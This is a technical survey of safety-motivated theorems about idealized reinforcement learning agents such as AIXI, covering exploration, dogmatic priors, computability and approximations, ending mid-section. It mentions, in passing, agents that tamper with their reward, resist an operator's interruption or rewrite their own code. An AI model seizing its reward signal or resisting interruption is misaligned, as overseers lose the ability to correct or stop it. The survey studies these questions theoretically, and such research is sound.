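# Formal safety theorems about idealized reinforcement learning agents before 2023

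## The idealized agents and the form of a safety theorem

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn to act by trial and error. Such a program, called an agent, receives a numerical reward after every action and has to find out for itself which behaviour brings the most reward. Between about 2010 and 2022, before anyone had built a very capable agent of this kind, a small group of researchers tried to prove theorems about whether such agents would tamper with their own reward, resist an operator who interrupts them, rewrite their own code, or run into disaster while exploring. The agents in these proofs are mathematical objects. Some are too powerful for any computer to run, and others act in environments small enough to write out in full.

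### Actions, rewards and environments

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks for some goal. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) mentions a chess player that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

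A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. An environment, written $\nu$, is the matching rule for the other side: it gives a probability for each possible percept from the history and the latest action. The letter $\mu$ usually stands for the true environment. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every possible history, and so they fix how much reward the agent can expect. That expectation is the value of the policy:

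$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\text{history}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, \text{history}\right]$$

The $\gamma_k$ are discount weights, which make later rewards count for less; without them, an endless sum of rewards could be infinite. $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards, and dividing by it keeps the value between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 99 per cent of the weight falls within the next 459 steps, so the agent practically ignores anything much later. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value, $V^*_\nu$, after every history.

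Textbook reinforcement learning mostly assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The optimal value then obeys a short recursion, the Bellman equation (here without the normalizing factor):

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows.

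In a history-based environment, the next output may depend on the whole past. Leike's example is a trip to the supermarket, where the shopper has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it. One can treat such an environment as Markov by defining the state as the entire history, but then no state ever occurs twice, so a method that learns by revisiting states cannot learn. Much of the theory of MDPs also assumes ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. The general theory does not make this assumption, which holds for a video game that restarts after each loss but fails for a robot that drives off a cliff.

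### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard algorithms for MDPs return later, because they respond differently to interruption. Both keep a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Suppose the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$. Q-learning then corrects the entry as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

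Sarsa waits until the agent has picked its next action $a'$ and uses that action's entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

In both rules the bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the fresh estimate. The rules differ only in the maximum. Suppose that in $s'$ a good action has the entry 10 and a bad one has −100, and that the agent picks the bad one a tenth of the time to explore. With $\gamma$ close to 1, Q-learning values arrival in $s'$ at 10, as if the agent would act perfectly from there on. Sarsa values it on average at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, which accounts for the agent's exploration. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, while Q-learning is off-policy, meaning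 that it learns the value of a different behaviour, here the best one.

Proofs that Q-learning converges to the optimal values assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They also assume that the agent keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each state. Leike noted in 2016 that no convergence guarantee was known for nonlinear approximations, which include the neural networks that replace the table in large problems.

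### Weighing every environment at once

Q-learning learns values directly, without modeling its environment. Hutter's agent AIXI, the other main subject of the theorems, instead starts with a weight on every environment that a computer program could generate and plans using all of them.

The weights come from program length. The complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can output a million zeros, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives an environment whose shortest program is $\ell$ bits long a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter credits the scheme to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

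Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes's rule. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that came with a working demonstration of these agents on small grids, writes the update after a percept $e$ as

$$w(\nu \mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

Here $\nu(e)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ assigned to the observed percept, and the mixture $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction. An environment gains weight if it assigned the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. No percept can raise a weight that starts at zero, which is why the universal prior gives every candidate environment a positive weight.

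This example shows how the update can change an action. An agent acts for two steps, choosing between two levers at each step. The right lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the left lever gives 1 or 0. The agent considers two environments possible. The left lever gives 1 with probability 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B. Suppose the shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 5 bits, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. The raw weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to initial probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

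Pulling left has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, which is higher than the right lever's 0.5. The agent pulls left and gets 0. This outcome had a probability of 0.1 in environment A and 0.9 in B. Multiplying these probabilities by the weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.08 and 0.18. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives new weights of about 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. The left lever's expected reward is now only about 0.35, so the agent switches to the right.

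Planning over both steps strengthens the case for pulling the left lever first. If the agent starts with the left lever, it can stay there after a win and switch after a loss, which makes the second step worth 0.78 on average. If it starts with the right lever, it learns nothing, because that lever has the same chance of winning in A and B, and the second step is worth 0.74. The difference of 0.04 is the value of the information. The calculation includes no bonus for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI's exploration in the same way. The agent investigates when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward and otherwise stops, which in some environments is too early.

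### The AIXI equation

AIXI does with all programs what the agent at the levers did with two. Hutter's longer exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the main idea as a substitution: where the Bellman equations call for the true environment, which the agent does not know, AIXI puts the universal mixture. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter fits the choice of the action at step $k$ on one line:

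$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. The last sum adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts are the real past, so a program that gets any of those percepts wrong drops out of the sum. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs this way. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

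The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums over percepts alternate with maxima over actions, because the agent will have seen each percept before it chooses the next action. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. It averages over the last percept, picks the best last action, averages over the percept before that, and so on to the present. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its value. Bayes's rule would also divide by the probability of the past, but that divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

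No computer can evaluate this expression exactly, so Leike treats AIXI as a description of what strong AI might be like if we ignore the details of learning and approximation, rather than as a plan for building it.

### Who studied these agents, and why

Much of the work came from Hutter's group at the Australian National University, where Leike and Aslanides wrote their theses. Most of the rest came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the company DeepMind, often through the same few people. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists the extensions of AIXI that deal with safety. The earliest on the list are by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who in 2011 and 2012 considered agents that can modify themselves, falsify their observations or run as part of their own environment. These groups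 hoped that a clear account of the ideal case would show which problems any capable agent must face. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect player that searches the full tree of moves. Nobody can build such a player, but the idea explains why practical chess programs work. Hutter argued more directly that because AIXI is completely specified, whether it would hack its reward or manipulate its teacher becomes a mathematical question.

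The chess analogy is weaker than it looks, because practical chess programs do search trees, whereas today's large neural networks do not descend from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Orseau, concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. The remaining connection is a resemblance, which Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* to justify AIXI as a model of advanced agents, on the ground that large networks also favour simple explanations. Everitt and colleagues report an older doubt from the engineer Eric Drexler, that a very capable AI system need not be a goal-pursuing agent at all. Soares and Fallenstein themselves claimed only the first half of what a safety case needs, an understanding of which problem a system should solve. On their account, the second half, understanding why the actual system solves that problem,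 has to wait until the system exists.

### The four parts of a theorem

Each theorem specifies a class of agents, a class of environments, a property, and the idealizations that its proof requires. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety result is a recent example. The agents are Bayesian planners that allow for a huge loss that never occurs in the true environment, and that hand control to a mentor (a trusted human or policy) when their expected value falls too low. The environments are all those in a countable list, and they need not be Markov or ergodic. The property is roughly that the planner never causes a simply describable kind of event unless a mentor has already done so. The idealizations include exact planning and a list that contains the true environment.

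A theorem may cover every environment in its class, most of them, or just one. Several of the best-known results describe a single environment in which a plausible agent goes wrong. Such a result refutes a general claim of safety but does not show how common the failure is.

Four idealizations recur, though not every proof needs all of them. One is unbounded computation, which lets the agent find the best action exactly, however long the search. But Leike points out that while unlimited computing power would solve chess immediately, an agent in an unknown environment would still have to learn how that environment works.

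Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among those the agent considers possible. Leike calls it weak when the agent considers every computable environment, since the known laws of physics appear to be computable. It is a strong assumption for an agent that considers only a few environments, and updating by Bayes's rule cannot add the true one if it is missing. The assumption can fail even for AIXI, which considers every computable environment. AIXI is itself incomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among those the first considers.

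A theorem that describes a limit assumes infinite time. Aslanides gives the awkward example of a trap, a state with very low reward and no way out. An agent that falls into one counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. A guarantee about the limit can therefore hold for an agent that has already failed irreversibly.

The last idealization is that the agent sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a chess program but not for a robot, whose computer is a physical object that other things in the room can alter. In the basic model, nothing can switch the agent off, edit its code or reach the counter that records its reward, so researchers who wanted to prove theorems about these dangers first had to add them to the environment by hand.

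## What a universal agent is guaranteed to learn

Even in the basic model, without these dangers, AIXI's behavior is hard to predict. In some computable environments, AIXI never comes to act as well, on average, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter had conjectured that it eventually would in all of them. The reasons for this failure also limit what anyone can prove about AIXI's safety, because what an agent does depends on what it has learned.

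### Standards for an agent that starts out ignorant

No agent can act optimally from the first step in an environment it does not know, so theorists have proposed weaker standards. A policy is Bayes optimal if it has the highest value in the agent's mixture $\xi$, where a policy's value is its average over all environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI meets this standard by definition. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal.

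Neither of these standards compares the agent with the best policy for the environment it is actually in. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two that do. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the same gap vanishes on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right] \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

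Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and the limit has to hold with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ of the class. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference between the strong and weak standards with two levers that give a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. The strong standard requires the probability of pulling the better lever to approach 1, while the weak standard only requires the fraction of pulls that use the better lever to approach 1. An agent that pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, since it does this just 20 times in the first million steps. It is not strongly optimal, because it never stops making these pulls and each one loses the same amount of expected reward.

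### Why AIXI can stop exploring

Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture in 2010. The proof uses the effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry all but a small fraction of the discount weight. In Leike's short version, the agent has two actions in an environment $\mu$. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The exploring action leads through a corridor where every reward is 0, then back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it, so an agent that enters at step $t$ gets zero reward over all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight.

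If AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often, its true value at each entry would be at most $1/t$, which shrinks to zero. Its estimate of that value would also shrink to zero, because a Bayesian agent's predictions about the policy it follows converge to the truth. But $\mu$ is deterministic and assigned probability 1 to everything that happened, so its weight never falls below the initial weight $w(\mu)$. The safe action is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so AIXI always values that action at $w(\mu)/2$ or more and cannot keep choosing an action that it values at less. There is therefore a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never enters the corridor.

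A second environment is identical up to $t_0$, but after that the exploring action gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history in both environments, so it acts the same in both, and in the second it receives 1/2 per step forever when it could have received 1. The second environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, but never enough for exploring again to maximize expected reward. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. It holds for every prior that gives weight to all computable environments, although the environment in which the agent fails differs from prior to prior.

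AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently. In some smaller classes of environment, this is enough for strong asymptotic optimality. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent achieves it in ergodic finite-state MDPs if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an environment from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible part of a growing horizon. With the usual geometric discounting, the horizon stays constant, and Leike notes that the guarantee then fails even in these environments.

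### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's result leaves open whether AIXI at least does well in simple, forgiving environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even this depends on the prior. Many universal priors exist because the length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction the choice matters little, since changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

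Their construction starts with any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. They define an environment $\rho$ that produces the same percepts as $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first deviation, $\rho$ gives reward 0 forever. They then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it is a universal prior. After normalization, $\rho$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to zero reward forever.

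Experience cannot correct this belief while the agent follows $\pi$, because $\rho$ and $\xi$ then assign the same probability to every percept and Bayes's rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. A deviation has value 0 in $\rho$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099 in the example. As long as $V^\pi_\xi$, the value of following $\pi$, stays above $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one, so the agent never makes the deviation that would show the belief to be wrong.

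Leike and Hutter apply this to a task where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, so does AIXI with the matching prior, which makes it worse than tossing a coin. The construction fails only for an agent that looks a single step ahead, since no later punishment can deter it. The construction also shows that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior with which AIXI's initial value is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's in every environment.

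Bayes optimality is relative to the prior. An AIXI agent that is optimal under its own prior can score close to the lowest possible value under another prior, and a policy that does nothing can score close to the highest.

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it. If a challenger dominated a policy $\pi$, there would be a first history after which the two choose different actions and the challenger gains by it. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does and 0 forever otherwise. A program for this environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. The challenger does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not dominate $\pi$. Since the argument works for any policy, Pareto optimality does not distinguish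 AIXI from an agent that acts at random or not at all.

### Claims of the form "AIXI would do X"

"AIXI" is therefore the name of a family of agents, one for each universal prior, and its members can behave in almost any way. Some AIXI will follow a given computable policy that seizes control of its reward signal, and another, for as long as it expects a little reward, will follow a given computable policy that leaves the signal alone. So the claim that some AIXI would do X is nearly empty, and the claim that every AIXI would do X is false for most behaviours that matter to safety. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the prior even determines whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them. A definite theorem about AIXI needs a condition on the agent's beliefs, such as near certainty that a particular action yields the maximum reward.

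Leike and Hutter call the machines behind dogmatic priors unnatural, and it is fair to object that nobody would choose such a prior, but it is hard to define a natural machine. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. The dogmatic machine does fairly well on this test. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it can simulate the ordinary machine using 7 extra bits, and the number of extra bits needed in the other direction is mainly the length of the program for $\pi$, which is small for a simple policy. The test also replaces the arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank all machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for does not exist. An informal argument about AIXI with a sensible prior may still be correct,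 but it then depends mostly on which priors count as sensible.

### Agents that keep exploring

AIXI fails because it stops exploring, so the obvious repair is to make the agent keep exploring. Lattimore and Hutter first showed the limit of this repair, proving that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long unbroken runs of "down", or its value would keep dropping by a fixed amount. In a second environment, the payoffs are the same until the agent makes one more such run, after which every "down" pays 1. The agent never makes that run, so it never discovers the higher reward.

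The weak standard allows exploration to continue forever if it becomes rare enough, and Lattimore and Hutter built an agent that meets it. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits the whole history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it also starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. These bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps.

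The proof assumes geometric discounting. The agent moves down the list only when an environment mispredicts a percept, and it never moves past the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment. Suppose the optimal policy for that environment did badly on average in the true one. Then infinitely many bursts would begin when a better plan was available. The bursts grow longer than the effective horizon, which is constant, so each late burst has the same small chance of following the better plan by luck. With infinitely many attempts, one succeeds with probability 1. The result would contradict the environment the agent had settled on and force the agent to move down the list again, which is impossible.

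This agent is incomputable, because no program can always find the first environment that fits. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy can do as well, because an environment can run the policy's program and reward only the action the policy doesn't take. Later work on safe interruptibility modified the agent to tolerate interruptions.

Thompson sampling extends the idea to environments that involve chance. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it from a 1933 method for choosing among slot machines. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so it may never find a favorable but unlikely one worth testing, whereas a Thompson sampling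 agent occasionally acts as if that hypothesis were true. Under the dogmatic prior above, the agent would ignore the supposed punishment after about one draw in a hundred, and could then discover that the punishment does not exist.

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero for any prior that gives the true environment positive weight. The agent may still make infinitely many bad mistakes, but their probability goes to zero over time. The proof gives no convergence rate, and the agent is not strongly optimal. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero too.

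The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines in which one known arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, and one of $n$ other arms, the agent doesn't know which, gives exactly 1. The Bayes-optimal agent always chooses the known arm. Thompson sampling tries $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the best one. With 100 unknown arms and a reward of 0.995 from the known arm, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.5 units of reward over 100 steps, while Thompson sampling loses about 50.

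Other agents explore more deliberately. As Aslanides describes it, BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy but calculates how much information it could gain by exploring, and explores for a whole effective horizon when that amount is large enough. BayesExp is weakly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that a related agent, Inq, is strongly optimal if its horizon is bounded. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Inq chooses at random when to explore.

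Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee safety. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues later proved that, under a mild assumption, an agent that explores this thoroughly ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### A universal agent without a world model

All these agents predict their environment and use the predictions to plan, but much of practical reinforcement learning, including Q-learning, does neither. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave the first proof of this kind for a model-free agent, which they call AIQI. For each available action, AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then continues as usual. It makes this prediction with a Bayesian mixture over many candidate predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward,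 but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal: with probability 1, the gap to the optimal value eventually stays below $\varepsilon$ or arbitrarily close to it. The proof relies on the agent's random actions, which give every short sequence of actions a fixed minimum probability. A persistent error about any short detour would therefore show up in the agent's predictions about its own behaviour, but those predictions converge to the truth. So the agent eventually chooses nearly the best next action, both where it is and wherever a short detour could take it. Adding up the small remaining losses along such a detour bounds the total gap. The gap need not reach zero because the random actions lose some reward. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires $\tau$ to be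 at most 1 in 10,000.

The main assumption is a form of realizability called a grain of truth. The candidate predictors must include the correct one for AIQI's own future rewards, but those rewards depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The guarantee also covers only experience that AIQI generates itself. If AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it may learn the value of that policy's behaviour instead of its own, and Kim and Lee construct cases in which it remains suboptimal as a result. AIXI can become optimal from such a history whenever any policy can.

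## The computability of AIXI and guarantees for its approximations

AIXI is incomputable, so a theorem about it can be relevant to a real system only through an approximation. How closely a program can approximate AIXI depends on how incomputable AIXI is. The standard scale for degrees of incomputability is the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Levels of incomputability

The hierarchy sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating "there is" and "for all" clauses they need before a program can check the rest. Whether a program p halts is a question with one "there is" clause, because p halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. Running p can confirm that it halts but can't confirm that it never halts.

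| Level | Example | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ (computable) | Is n prime? | Answer and stop |
| Σ₁ | Does p ever halt? | Confirm a yes |
| Π₁ | Does p run forever? | Confirm a no |
| Δ₂ (limit computable) | Does p halt while q runs forever? | Keep a guess that ends up right |
| Π₂ | Does p halt on every input? | Not even that, in general |
| Δ₃ | Does p halt on every input while q fails to halt on some input? | Keep a guess that ends up right, if it can consult a device that answers halting questions |

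For the Δ₂ question of whether p halts and q does not, a program can start with the guess "no", switch to "yes" if it sees p halt, and switch to "no" permanently if it sees q halt. The guess is eventually right, but an observer cannot always tell whether it will change again. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, require any ideal agent to be at least limit computable. An ordinary computer cannot converge to an agent that is not limit computable, so such an ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research.

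Solomonoff's prior, the part of AIXI that predicts, passes this test in its simplest form. It gives a string $x$ the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ whenever one of them has printed $x$. The total rises toward $M(x)$, so $M$ is limit computable, and whether $M(x)$ exceeds a given number is even a Σ₁ question.

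*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no program computes $M$ exactly. If one did, a second program could use it to print a sequence in which each bit is 0 if $M$ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Each printed bit then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the first $t$ bits have a weight of at most $2^{-t}$. But $M$ gives the first $t$ bits of any computable sequence at least some fixed positive weight, however large $t$ is. If that minimum is $2^{-100}$, the first 101 bits contradict it, because their weight is at most $2^{-101}$.

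Prediction uses the ratio $M(xy)/M(x)$, which is the probability that $y$ follows $x$. The estimates of both terms rise as computation continues, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, and the ratio is limit computable but not Σ₁. One variant of the prior excludes all programs that print only finitely many bits. For some universal machines, this variant is not limit computable, because whether a program prints forever is a Π₂ question.

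### Ties between actions

AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, an environment could run AIXI's program and give reward 0 as long as the agent's actions match the program's, then reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its program. The expected value of deviating would always be at least the environment's prior weight, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own program, which is a contradiction.

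One way to try to show that AIXI is limit computable is to have a program estimate each action's value with increasing accuracy and choose the action with the highest estimate. This choice may never settle if two actions are tied. For example, suppose actions α and β are both worth 0.5. The program's estimate for α is always 0.5, but its estimate for β at stage $k$ is $0.5 + (-1)^k/k$, so the action with the higher estimate changes at every stage. If the true values differed, the estimates would eventually separate and the choice would settle. Either action would do here, but the program cannot determine that their values are equal.

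Leike and Hutter use this to prove a hardness result. In one version of their construction, the environment draws a hidden input for a program p. Action β gives reward 1 forever, while action α does so only if p halts on the hidden input, and otherwise gives 0. The two actions tie exactly when p halts on every input, so if an agent prefers α in ties, its choice of action decides a Π₂ question. The result depends heavily on this preference, because a policy that always takes β is also optimal and is trivial to compute. In general, Leike and Hutter prove that settling ties adds at most one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so if the values are Δ₂, some optimal policy is Δ₃.

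A second obstacle, independent of ties, comes from Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite horizon. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing percepts, and the definition counts only the rewards in futures that never stop. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent takes β. Applying this definition requires determining which futures go on forever, and Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machine, even an approximately optimal AIXI is not limit computable under it.

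They base their summary that AIXI is not limit computable on that theorem, which covers the original definition with discounting. For a corrected definition, which counts every reward, they prove that exact AIXI is at most Δ₃ and leave open whether it is lower. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still write only that it may be that hard. They favour agents built on reflective oracles partly because those have a limit-computable version.

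Ties stop being a problem if the program keeps its current choice unless another action's estimate is higher by more than some margin. With a margin of 0.01, the choice between α and β above stops changing after stage 100. Small losses at successive steps add up, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the margin must be about a hundredth of ε, the total loss one is willing to accept. Leike and Hutter's proof rounds values to a grid, which has a similar effect. Their main result is that under the corrected definition, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine and every positive ε. If an agent knows a computable environment from the start, ε-optimal behaviour is computable, so the remaining level of uncomputability comes from not knowing the environment.

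They add that ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, and conclude that requiring only ε-optimal policies is "not very restrictive". That conclusion is fair if only reward matters, but it is less convincing for safety.

### AIXItl and its proofs

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps. As Leike describes it, the agent first goes through every proof up to some length $n$ in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It keeps programs that output both an action and an estimate of their future reward, provided a proof shows that the estimate is never too high. Before each action, the agent runs each of these programs for at most $t$ steps and follows the one with the highest estimate.

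The intended guarantee is that AIXItl does at least as well as the best program within these limits whose value has a short enough proof. This requires an enormous amount of computation, because there are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of up to 100 bits and the agent may have to run a large share of them before every action. AIXItl also can't use a program that lacks a short enough proof, however well that program would perform. The proofs concern only reward, so they don't restrict what a qualifying program does in other respects.

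Leike constructed a universal machine on which no program ever qualifies. The machine uses a program q that searches the consequences of Peano arithmetic for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. At time step $k$, the machine first runs q for $k$ steps. If q halts, the machine outputs a value of 2, above the maximum of 1. Otherwise it does what an ordinary machine would do. If arithmetic is consistent, q never halts and the machine always behaves like the ordinary one. But a proof that an estimate is never too high would require a proof that q never halts, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The list of qualified programs therefore stays empty for all values of $t$, $l$ and $n$.

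This machine simulates the ordinary machine with no extra bits, which counts against the objection that it is contrived like the machines behind dogmatic priors. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. Running the limit-computable approximation of AIXI on a fixed computation budget also gives a computable agent, and unlike AIXItl, that agent converges to AIXI as the budget grows.

### The Monte Carlo approximation

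In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run in reasonable time, replacing both its prediction and planning components.

For learning, they replaced the class of all programs with context trees, which predict each bit of a percept from at most the last $D$ bits of the history. Each leaf of a tree represents one pattern of recent bits and stores how many zeros and ones followed it. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the estimated probability of another one is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and no zeros give 0.875. A tree's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe its shape. Averaging over the trees one by one would take time of order $2^{2^D}$, but context tree weighting, a method from data compression, computes the same average in time proportional to $D$.

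For planning, they replaced the full search with random sampling. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, a complete plan for 10 steps has about $10^{18}$ branches. Their search instead simulates one possible future at a time and stores the average reward that followed each action. To decide which action to simulate next, it adds a bonus to each average:

$$\text{scaled average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

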